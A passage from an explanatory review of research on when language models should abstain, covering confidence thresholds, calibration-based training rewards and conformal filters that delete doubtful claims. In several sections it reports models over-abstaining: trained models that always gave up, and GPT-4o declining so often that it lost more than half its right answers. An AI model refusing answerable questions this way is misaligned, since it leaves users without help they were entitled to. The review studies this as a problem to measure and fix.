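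Abstention can catch some of the remaining errors. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, split a scientific claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. A separate program scores how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition, and the system abstains if no essential condition gets a clear verdict. An operator can adjust the cut-off for abstaining without retraining. Withholding the least certain answers reduced errors substantially, while the choice of language model made only a modest difference to accuracy. But the method only compares claims with the supplied evidence, so it can't catch a claim that accurately repeats a wrong or outdated source.

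### What control by abstention requires

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, set out what a model must do before an operator can control its errors this way. The operator picks a threshold t between 0 and 1, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. They list four requirements:

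- A single trained model works at every threshold, so changing t needs no retraining.
- At t = 0, where guessing is allowed, the model is at least as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way.
- Errors fall steadily as t rises, and approach zero as t approaches 1.
- The share of right answers among those given is at least t. Among the questions the model declines, the share it would have got right is below t.

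The last requirement has two parts because either one alone is easy to meet. A model will usually meet the first if it answers only the question it is most confident about, and it will meet the second if it never abstains.

If the overall error rate falls as t rises, that is weak evidence of control, because abstaining at random lowers it too. The ByteDance researchers therefore also track the number of right answers per wrong answer, which random abstention doesn't change.

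Even when a model meets all four requirements, the operator can't choose its exact error rate. The threshold sets a minimum accuracy for the answers the model gives, and the actual accuracy may be much higher.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

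p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L)

The table applies the rule to a question that the model has an 80% chance of getting right.

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Threshold | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | Abstain |

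Kalai and colleagues propose awarding 75% of a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, which gives the same threshold as L = 3.

A perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 75% confident may get far fewer than 25% of its answers wrong, because it may be much more confident in most of them. Suppose such a model faces 1,000 questions and has a 98% chance of being right on 500 of them, 80% on 200 and 40% on 300. With a 75% threshold, it answers 700 questions and gets about 10 + 40 = 50 wrong, an error rate among answers of 7.1%. A 50% threshold gives the same result because no question falls between the two. With a 90% threshold, the model answers only the 500 easiest questions and the error rate drops to 2%. An operator who wanted an error rate of exactly 5% couldn't get it with any threshold.

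A 75% confidence threshold limits a calibrated model to errors on at most 25% of the questions it answers, but a badly calibrated model can exceed that limit. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate scorer, called a selector, to judge whether answers from the open model Qwen3-14B were right. They calibrated its scores on 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA and withheld every answer that scored below the threshold. They then applied the selector, without recalibrating it, to NQ-Open, whose questions come from Google searches.

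| Threshold | Highest error rate if calibrated | TriviaQA: errors among answers (coverage) | NQ-Open: errors among answers (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 16.2% (41%) | 45.7% (14.7%) |
| 85% | 15% | 11.3% (20.9%) | 33.8% (4.3%) |

On TriviaQA the error rates stayed below the limit, as they should. On NQ-Open they were well above it, even though the selector declined most of the questions. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a listed answer word for word. A reviewer checked 62 responses that the automatic grader had marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. The sample wasn't random, so it can't give a corrected error rate. Still, an operator who applied the 85% threshold to the new questions could not have known in advance that the measured error rate would triple.

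To choose a threshold that meets a target error rate, an operator needs a sample of answers, marked correct or incorrect, to the kind of questions the system will receive. The next section covers methods that use such a sample to provide a statistical guarantee.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to meet their requirements. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

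The obvious approach is to state the threshold in the prompt. For each problem, the researchers drew a threshold t at random and told the model the scoring rule. The model got 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This penalty, L = t/(1 − t), makes t the best threshold.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, changing the threshold in the prompt hardly changed how often the model abstained. The model abstained too often at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and still answered some questions at t = 1, where the penalty is infinite. It became more cautious and made fewer errors as training went on, but a stricter threshold didn't improve the ratio of right to wrong answers. An operator would have had no way to adjust how cautious the model was.

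The ByteDance researchers blame a noisy training signal. Terven and colleagues had a similar failure. In the version they trained on all the thresholds, raising the requested threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage on TriviaQA by only two percentage points. Their explanation is more specific. Their training method scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same question. If every attempt is an answer and none is an abstention, a higher threshold lowers all the scores equally, so the differences between them don't change and the model learns nothing about the threshold. The ByteDance runs used a related method, so the same thing may have happened there, but neither team tested this explanation.

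What did work was to leave the threshold out of the prompt. The model answers every question and states a confidence p, and a simple program withholds the answer if p is below t. To reward honest values of p, Wu and colleagues averaged the score over every possible threshold. They first rescaled the scores to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which keeps the best threshold at t. An answer with confidence p counts as given for every threshold up to p and as withheld for every threshold above it. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average is

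R = ∫₀ᵖ (2v − 1) dt + ∫ₚ¹ (2t − 1) dt = 2pv − p² = v − (p − v)²

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model earns a point for being right and loses the squared gap between its confidence and the result, which is the Brier score for a single answer. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. With a 60% chance of being right, for example, a model that states 60% earns 0.36 on average, and one that states 90% earns 0.27.

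A variant gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1:

R = [v · ln(p/ε) + (1 − v) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))] / ln((1 − ε)/ε)

Here ε is a small constant, and p must stay between ε and 1 − ε. This reward changes fastest at the extremes, so raising confidence in a wrong answer from 98% to 99% lowers the reward much more than raising confidence from 50% to 51%.

The researchers also tried a method that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. Their usual training procedure includes a second network, the critic, that learns to predict whether an attempt will succeed, and they used its prediction as the confidence score.

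They tested all of these on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The table's last column gives their measure of how much abstention helps. It is the logarithm of the factor by which abstention raises the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds.

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | AUROC | Calibration error | Gain from abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
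| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Squared-gap reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic reward | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 1.20 |

When allowed to guess, the trained models were at least as accurate as the model given ordinary reinforcement learning. Their errors fell quickly as the threshold rose, and the squared-gap and critic versions also came close to meeting the matching requirement.

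The last column measures improvement, not the final level. A gain of 0.80 means about 2.2 times as many right answers per wrong one, which takes the small model from 0.65 to roughly 1.5. GPT-5 improves by a factor of only 1.2, but it goes from 2.1 to 2.6, so it would still have been the better choice for someone who wanted reliable answers to these problems.

On SimpleQA, a harder test of factual knowledge, the squared-gap model got only 5.8% of questions right without further training. Its earlier training had made its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.66 for Grok-4 and 0.84 for GPT-5. The model's calibration error also fell, from 0.82 to 0.46. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but well above Grok-4's 0.31, though the abstract describes it as on a par with both.

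A calibration error of 0.46 is far too high for controlling the error rate. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the model either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 54% of the SimpleQA questions. Since it could get at most 5.8% of the questions right, it must have given wrong answers to at least 40%, and at least 88% of the answers it gave were wrong. A calibrated model would have been wrong on at most half of the questions it answered. The mathematics training taught the model something general about which of its answers are more doubtful, but its confidence scores would need recalibrating on factual questions before an operator could use them.

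The same team adapted the method to long answers, where withholding the whole answer because of one doubtful step would be wasteful. The model gives each step a confidence score, and the interface highlights steps that score below the threshold. The training data shows only whether the final answer was right, so the researchers had to combine the step scores into one number. Multiplying them made the individual scores too high, because ten steps at 80% each give a suitably low product of 11% even when several of the steps are wrong. Using the lowest score worked better because it trains the model to identify the weakest step. On BeyondAIME, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the calibration error was still 0.26.

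### Whether models act on their own confidence

Most people who use a chatbot can't add a filter to its output, so they depend on the model to decide when to abstain and can at most ask it to be careful. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study led by Google DeepMind, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) examined how models make that decision. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, and first measured each model's confidence when it had to choose one. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, are now a few generations old.

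When given a fifth option, to abstain, GPT-4o took it on 56.6% of the questions. It was more likely to abstain when its initial confidence had been lower, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. Initial confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers measured how Gemma's internal activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it responded. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed confidence down and 7.0% when they pushed it up. This is good evidence that models use something like confidence to decide whether to answer, but it also shows that such an adjustment can do little to make the answers more accurate. Accuracy among the questions Gemma answered was 59.2% with confidence pushed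 down and 53.7% with it pushed up. Gemma's confidence did not distinguish well between its right and wrong answers, so making it more cautious removed many of both.

In the last experiment, the researchers told each model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but none followed the instruction exactly. The researchers measured how large a rise in the threshold, in points, one extra point of confidence would offset. A model that compared the two directly would score 1. Gemma scored 0.66, so it gave its confidence about two thirds of the weight it gave the threshold. DeepSeek scored 1.05, Qwen 1.49 and GPT-4o 1.80.

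GPT-4o also had a strong general tendency to abstain. According to the fitted formula, with a confidence of 80% and a stated threshold of only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. An operator could test the model and adjust the threshold in the prompt to compensate, but would have to repeat the test for every model and perhaps every wording. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o barely affected Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. The researchers then tested 20 paraphrases on Gemma and used the one that made it abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. At that threshold, 13 of the paraphrases made it abstain more than 80% of the time.

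They also found that the confidence a model stated when asked separately helped predict whether it would abstain, even after they accounted for the probabilities it had assigned to the options. The stated confidence was a worse predictor of whether the answer was right than those probabilities were, so a model's decision to abstain can depend partly on the worse signal. Operators who can read the probabilities therefore have a reason to apply the threshold outside the model.

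### Learning when to give up

An instruction to be careful can work better if training has given it a consistent meaning. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models with 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c between them for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know" or undoing a change to a database. By the earlier reasoning, a model that maximises this reward should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above c.

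With standard reinforcement learning, this reward often produced a model that always gave up. Training depends on differences between attempts, so once nearly every attempt at a task is a fallback, the model has almost nothing to learn from. A small change in c could also reverse this behavior. In a maze task, the agent almost never took the safe exit at c = 0.1, but always took it at any value of 0.3 or more.

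The remedy was to maximise a different quantity, where p_S is the probability of success on a task and p_E the probability of an error:

(1 − c) · ln p_S + c · ln(1 − p_E)

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so abstaining every time is never a good solution. However, c no longer works as a simple threshold. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem and c is 0.8. The original reward is highest when the model always abstains, but the new formula is highest when it attempts the problem 40% of the time, which gives it a 20% chance of an error.

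Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with five values of c at once, each paired with its own sentence in the prompt. The sentences ranged from an instruction to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer (c = 0) to an instruction to be quite careful and avoid guessing (c = 0.8). On AIME problems, switching from the most optimistic sentence to the most careful one cut the overall error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, but also lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points.

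The drop in errors is smaller when measured only over the answers the model gave. Assuming the model always answered under the most optimistic instruction, it got 20.9% of the problems right under that instruction and 17.8% under the most careful one, where it answered only about 27% of them. The careful instruction made it much better at giving up on problems it could not solve, but a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

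Unlike the ByteDance experiment with stated thresholds, this one produced a single model whose level of caution changes with its prompt. Five fixed sentences may be easier to learn than a continuous range of numbers, but the training objective also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered. An operator can use the sentences to choose among five levels of caution, but can't tell from them what error rate each level will produce.

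A separate selector may control errors with less computing than reinforcement learning. Terven and colleagues compared several kinds of reinforcement learning with their selector on the same model. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own judgement of its answers, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, averaged over both thresholds. Their refinements to reinforcement learning helped or hurt depending on the random starting point. Twelve of these runs took almost 24 hours of computing, while three runs of the selector took under two. On NQ-Open, though, no method scored better than a system that never answered.

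### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

The questions discussed so far have answers, even if the model might not know them, but real users also ask questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises and some about events after the model's training.

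Two of the models tested were ordinary chat models given extra training to reason at length before answering. This training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it made the models more accurate on answerable questions. Their reasoning often mentioned that something was missing, but they gave a definite final answer anyway. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy further but left abstention the same or worse. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. A prompt describing when to abstain helped, which suggests that the models could often detect the problem but had not learned to act on it.

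Later work confirms the pattern and suggests it is fairly easy to fix. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary counterparts and again found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning versions. The models usually noticed the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning. A reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average, without harming the models' ability to answer. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a study of instructions for robots, found that the newer GPT 5.4 also abstained less when set to reason harder.

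In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained a model to abstain from unanswerable questions using only one problem, which asks for the cost of a payphone call but omits the initial price per minute. They gave a frozen copy of the model a two-sentence instruction that allowed it to abstain, then trained the original to imitate the copy without seeing the instruction. After ten updates, Qwen3-4B's rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions, including ones about history and science, rose from 47.0% to 86.1%. With the instruction alone, the rate was 74.8%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, mostly because the trained model declined to answer 3.2% of them.

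The researchers tried six other unanswerable problems. Four produced large gains and two produced almost none, and none did as well as the payphone problem. The effect was much smaller in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Still, if ten updates can nearly double a model's rate of correct abstention, the low rates in *AbstentionBench* mostly reflect the models' training, and developers can change those rates. An operator who switches to a new version therefore shouldn't assume that it abstains as often as the old one.

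### What abstention costs

A common objection to abstention is that it lowers the error rate by making the model less useful. GPT-4o's results in the DeepMind study illustrate the problem. It got 63.7% of the questions right before it could abstain, but with that option it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. The error rate among its answers fell only from 36.3% to 30.9%, and it lost more than half of its right answers. The prompt had included a false warning that some questions might have no right answer among the options, which encouraged abstention.

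Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. For two of the models above, the table compares always answering, letting the model abstain, and never answering, which scores zero. The AIME figures are again based on the assumption that the model always answers under its most optimistic instruction.

| Model | Always answering: right / wrong | With abstention: right / wrong | Abstention beats always answering if | Abstention beats never answering if |
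|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 63.7% / 36.3% | 30.0% / 13.4% | L is above 1.5 | L is below 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 20.9% / 79.1% | 17.8% / 8.9% | L is above 0.04 | L is below 2.0 |

The objection is nearly right for GPT-4o, since abstaining is the best policy only for a narrow range of L. The mathematics model gives up so few right answers that abstention is worthwhile for almost any L up to 2. But at L = 9, which might suit a question about a drug dose, both models would do more harm than good even with abstention, and the operator should switch them off or find a better signal of which answers are wrong.

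The loss from abstaining therefore depends on how well the model or filter separates right answers from wrong ones. In one of the experiments on failing gracefully, caution even improved results. A model playing Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, won 77.4% of its games when it was trained with a reward for stopping safely and 67.4% when it was trained without one. Its errors fell from 17.0% to 6.0% with the reward. The researchers suspect that playing safe kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

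The formula also assigns every abstention a value of zero, which is often wrong. A customer who reads "I don't know" and reaches a staff member within a minute has lost little. A programmer who can test a suggestion in seconds may prefer a doubtful answer to none, if it comes with a warning. For someone with no other source of help, an abstention can be as harmful as an error.

Average coverage can hide which users get the fewest answers. Models make more errors on rare facts, so a good filter will withhold more answers about them. If a fifth of a hospital's questions concern rare diseases, a system that answers 80% of all the questions might answer 95% of those about common diseases and only 20% of those about rare ones, where doctors are likely to need the most help.

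## Filtering answers to meet a guaranteed error rate

On its own, a confidence threshold limits the error rate only if the confidence scores are accurate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that keeps the error rate on new answers below a target on average, even when the scores are inaccurate. It chooses the threshold using a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that people have already checked. Poor scores make the filter remove more text.

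### From checked answers to a threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this idea to answers that contain several claims. Their filter deletes the doubtful claims and keeps the rest of the answer. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring method rates each claim. One that worked well was to ask GPT-4 the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers included the claim.
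3. For each answer in the calibration set, a person marks every claim right or wrong, and the operator finds the lowest threshold at which all the surviving claims are right.
4. The operator sorts these thresholds and picks one by its rank.
5. The filter deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below the chosen threshold, and a model joins the rest into readable text.

For example, a biography might have four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the claim that scored 3 is false. Its threshold must be just above 3 to remove the false claim, which also removes the true claim that scored 1. An answer with no false claims has a threshold of 0. If an answer's highest-scoring claim is false, its threshold must be above every score, which removes all of its claims.

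With n calibration answers and a permitted error rate α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 answers and a target of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9, so the operator uses the 90th smallest of the 99 thresholds. Mohri and Hashimoto proved that

1 − α ≤ P(every surviving claim is right) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

In the example, the probability that a filtered answer contains no false claim is between 90% and 91%. An answer with no claims left counts as correct. The upper limit also requires that no two calibration answers share a threshold, which the researchers ensured by adding tiny random amounts to the scores.

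The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new question are equally likely to have come in any order. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but its value is unknown. Under exchangeability, that threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the thresholds for all 100 questions. The filter works whenever the new answer's threshold is among the lowest 90, so it has a 90% chance of success. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how good the scores are.

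The 90% is an average over both new questions and possible calibration sets. An operator normally has only one calibration set, and if its questions happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low. With 99 calibration examples and a 10% target error rate, the true success rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto found a standard deviation of about 9 points when they calibrated on 25 questions and tested on another 25, though some of that comes from testing on so few questions.

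They tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections, and checked the claims themselves. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% by removing about half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth of the claims.

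GPT-4's biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore described his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. The filtered version keeps only that he was a political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933. This is still an answer, but it omits the details of what he did.

### When little or nothing survives

In later tests, the same filter removed far more claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that with a 10% error target, it kept only 2% of claims in medical answers and 1% in biographies. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) reported that an average of 24% were kept when using the original frequency scores on a version of the same medical benchmark. The share of claims kept evidently depends heavily on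 implementation details.

A few false claims with top scores can make the filter empty nearly every answer. If 10 of the 99 calibration answers contain a false claim with the highest possible score, those 10 answers have the 10 highest thresholds. The 90th smallest threshold is then above every possible score, so the filter deletes everything, including all the true claims in the other 89 answers. Consistent errors cause the same problem for semantic entropy, except that they give the operator a false sense of safety rather than an empty answer.

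An empty answer counts as a success, so the guarantee limits the error rate across all answers but not among the non-empty ones. Suppose a filter with a 10% target removes every claim from 600 of 1,000 answers and leaves a false claim in 100 of the others. It has met its target, but a quarter of the 400 non-empty answers contain a false claim. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports how many filtered answers are not empty, what share of those are free of errors, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question.

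Better scores let a filter keep more text at the same error target. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four scores and raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. Noh and colleagues had three language models score each claim and combined the results. Their filter multiplies the claims' scores together one at a time, starting with the most certain claim, and stops when the product falls below a threshold. With scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. With a 10% error target, this method kept 50% of the claims in medical answers and 25% in biographies.

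Cherian and colleagues also proposed promising a lower probability of no false claims when a strict target would remove too much of an answer. For a GPT-3.5 answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% probability would have required deleting almost all of the text, but a 63% probability allowed nearly all of it to stay. Their method chooses a probability for each question so that about 70% of the claims are kept, and shows the user that probability. In their tests, most of the probabilities were between 50% and 85%, and they closely matched how often the filtered answers had no false claims.

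This helps a reader who can decide what to do with a 63% answer, but the operator no longer sets the error rate. When Noh and colleagues adjusted the adaptive method to keep about as many claims in biographies as their own method did, 72% of its filtered answers were free of errors, compared with 90% of theirs. The adaptive method still met its guarantee, which was weaker, but a hospital that needed 90% couldn't have used it.

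### Choosing among complete answers

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, keep or discard whole answers instead of cutting them up. The model writes 20 answers to a question, and their method scores each claim on the assumption that the claims before it are right. It multiplies the scores within each answer and discards answers whose product is below a threshold. It then picks at random from the remaining answers and "I don't know".

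In the experiments, abstaining had a weight of 0.1 and the 20 answers shared the other 0.9, or 0.045 each. If all 20 answers pass the threshold, the system abstains 10% of the time. If only four pass, their combined weight is 0.18, so the system abstains 0.1/(0.1 + 0.18), or about 36%, of the time. If none passes, it always abstains.

To set the threshold, the researchers calculate the chance of returning a false answer to each calibration question. They add up these chances, plus 1 for the worst case on the new question, and choose the lowest threshold at which the total is at most α(n + 1). With n = 99 calibration questions and a target error rate of α = 10%, the chances can add up to at most 9. Raising the threshold can increase the chance of a false answer to a question, because it may discard a right answer and leave a wrong one. The researchers therefore use each question's highest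 chance of a false answer at that threshold or any stricter one.

The guarantee again requires the questions to be exchangeable. It is exact only for systems that, like this one, choose from a fixed number of sampled answers. If a system instead draws directly from all the answers the model could write, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of samples per calibration question grows.

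The researchers compared this method with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. On mathematics problems, the filter left many solutions incomplete once the target success rate reached 60%. The sampling method produced more complete solutions. Among the questions it answered, the share with complete solutions rose as the target became stricter.

The sampling method's advantage on biographies is less clear. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, rated the biographies it returned as more complete and helpful. But when the judge also rated the abstentions, the heavily cut biographies from the original filter did better on average. Although both methods meet the same overall target, the biographies that the sampling method returned were slightly less likely to be entirely correct than the filter's non-empty ones.

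### Easy questions can hide hard ones

A filter can meet a 90% target on average by doing well on easy questions, even if it falls short on hard ones. For example, if 80% of the questions are easy, and 95% of the filtered answers to easy questions and 70% of those to hard questions are free of errors, the average is 90%.

Noh and colleagues found gaps of this kind in the original filter. With a target of 80%, it succeeded on 84% of the medical answers with a low risk of false claims but only 73% of those with a high risk. It also succeeded on 85% of biographies of the people with the most page views but only 74% of biographies of the people with the fewest. Users who ask about obscure people therefore get a weaker guarantee than the operator advertises.

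Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a 90% success rate for every possible question unless it returns answers too vague or empty to be useful. But an operator can divide questions into groups, such as common and rare diseases, and calibrate a separate threshold for each. When Noh and colleagues did this with their filter, its success rates in the low-, medium- and high-risk medical groups were all between 79% and 80%.

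Each group needs its own checked answers. With a 10% error target, a group with eight examples would need the ninth smallest of eight thresholds, so the filter can guarantee the target only by returning nothing. With nine examples, the filter uses the highest threshold, so the one answer that needs the strictest filtering determines how much is removed for the whole group. A 1% target requires at least 99 examples per group. The operator also has to choose the groups in advance, and a guarantee for rare diseases as a whole may not hold for a particular disease.

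Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, let the threshold vary with a question's estimated difficulty. Their method, Conditional Factuality Control, returns a set of sampled answers with a weaker guarantee, that at least one of them is right. A hard question gets a looser threshold, so the user sees more candidates. That helps if a program can test each candidate, but it is less useful to someone who can't tell which one is right.

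On artificial data with a 90% target, the success rate in the worst of ten difficulty groups was 57.4% with a single threshold and 88.7% with the varying threshold. On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, the varying threshold raised the success rate in the worst of five groups from 79.9% to 88.5%, but reduced the average number of answers returned from 4.7 to 2.4. The worst group was still below 95% because the guarantee covers averages weighted by the chosen measures of difficulty, not each group separately.

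The mathematics result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because a threshold that varied with difficulty but lacked the conformal correction also reached 88.5% in the worst group. Returning the answer that a separate checking model rated highest gave 86.5% in that group and 96.4% overall, with only one answer per question. The correction made more difference on the artificial data, where the threshold without it reached 84.3%.

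To guard against an unlucky calibration set, Ye and colleagues offer a second version of their method. It certifies, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that the particular threshold in use meets the target. It does this by aiming for a lower error rate than the operator asked for. This safety margin shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration examples, so halving it takes four times as many. The certificate also assumes that the difficulty measures are bounded, that the fitting procedure penalises extreme thresholds, and that the distribution of scores has no sudden jumps. It covers only the average error rate over all questions, not the rate for any one group.

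Such margins can be large. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters claims in models' descriptions of images to limit the average share of false claims among those kept. It uses 400 calibration examples and allows a 10% chance that the certificate is wrong. Its formulas imply that the measured share must be below about 4.6% to certify that the true share is at most 17%. The 12-point gap allows for chance and for the procedure's search over up to 20,000 possible thresholds.

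### Steps that depend on each other

Mohri and Hashimoto treat an answer as correct if each remaining claim is correct by itself. This works for a biography, but deleting a line from a calculation can leave later lines without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) includes a math solution from which the original filter deleted one of two formulas for the slope of a line but kept the next step, which begins "Setting these equal". The remaining steps might all be true, but a reader can't follow the argument.

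They introduced a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires every step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the earlier steps that the filter kept. GPT-4o draws a graph of how the steps depend on each other, and when the filter removes a step, it also removes every step that depends on it. For each answer, the calibration procedure finds the threshold at which the remaining steps form a valid argument. It then chooses one of these thresholds by rank, as before.

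On mathematics problems, this method met a 90% target while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and it kept nearly 90% with an 85% target. The original filter missed its targets under the stricter standard. The minimum success rate depends only on exchangeability and correct marking, so a bad graph can't invalidate it. A bad graph can, however, cause the filter to delete more claims than necessary.

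A coherent answer can still be incomplete. With a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter. When the researchers had GPT fill the gaps in the coherent outputs, the completed solutions had an error rate of 10.9%, compared with 16.6% for completions of outputs from the original filter and 28% for GPT's unaided answers. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover these completions, because GPT added new claims after the filtering.

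The graphs limit where the method can be used. GPT-4o had trouble drawing them for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical, with circular dependencies between claims. This matters little for biographies, where most claims can stand alone, but it matters more for long legal or scientific arguments, which have many steps and many dependencies.

### Who decides what is true

In all of these guarantees, "true" means accepted as true by the people or programs that check the calibration answers. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the data themselves because they found extensive errors in crowd workers' judgements from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as false. Different rules would have produced a different threshold with the same 90% guarantee.

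If a checker wrongly rejects true claims, the threshold rises, which makes the filter safer but removes more claims. But if the checker accepts plausible falsehoods, the threshold is too low. In the worst case, a checker who overlooks a false claim in 5% of filtered answers reduces a 90% guarantee to 85%. More calibration examples from the same checker won't fix this, since they contain the same kinds of mistakes.

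Researchers increasingly use language models as checkers to save labour. Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's judgements with those of one human on 372 claims about 50 images, and the two agreed on 86%. With an average of about seven claims per image, they would agree on every claim for only about a third of the images if the disagreements were independent. This matters for filters that promise a completely correct answer, because a single misjudged claim can change an answer's threshold. Models also tend to share errors, so a model that checks another's answers may accept the false claims that are most important to catch.

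### When the questions or the model change

Exchangeability fails when new users ask harder questions, when a company adds a new subject, or when it replaces the model. Chen and colleagues tested a change of model by calibrating the filter on claims from GPT-4 and applying it to answers from smaller open models. The share of error-free answers often fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was large on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target with one model, but they removed many more true claims to do so, and they behaved differently with other models.

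In a harsher test, the researchers replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims with false ones that a model rated as plausible enough to be its own output, and the success rate fell sharply. Recalibrating on answers with the same share of planted errors as the new ones let the filter meet its target again. However, this left many more answers empty, because recalibration can't improve how well the scores distinguish false claims from true ones.

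Even a change of settings can break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and the kind of questions the same and varied only the temperature and the numerical precision of the models' parameters. They used multiple-choice and classification questions, for which conformal prediction returns a set of options that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. The table gives the success rates for a 90% target, averaged over eight small models run at low temperature and low precision. In the mismatched columns, the researchers calibrated with one of 11 other combinations of settings.

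| Test | Same settings | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
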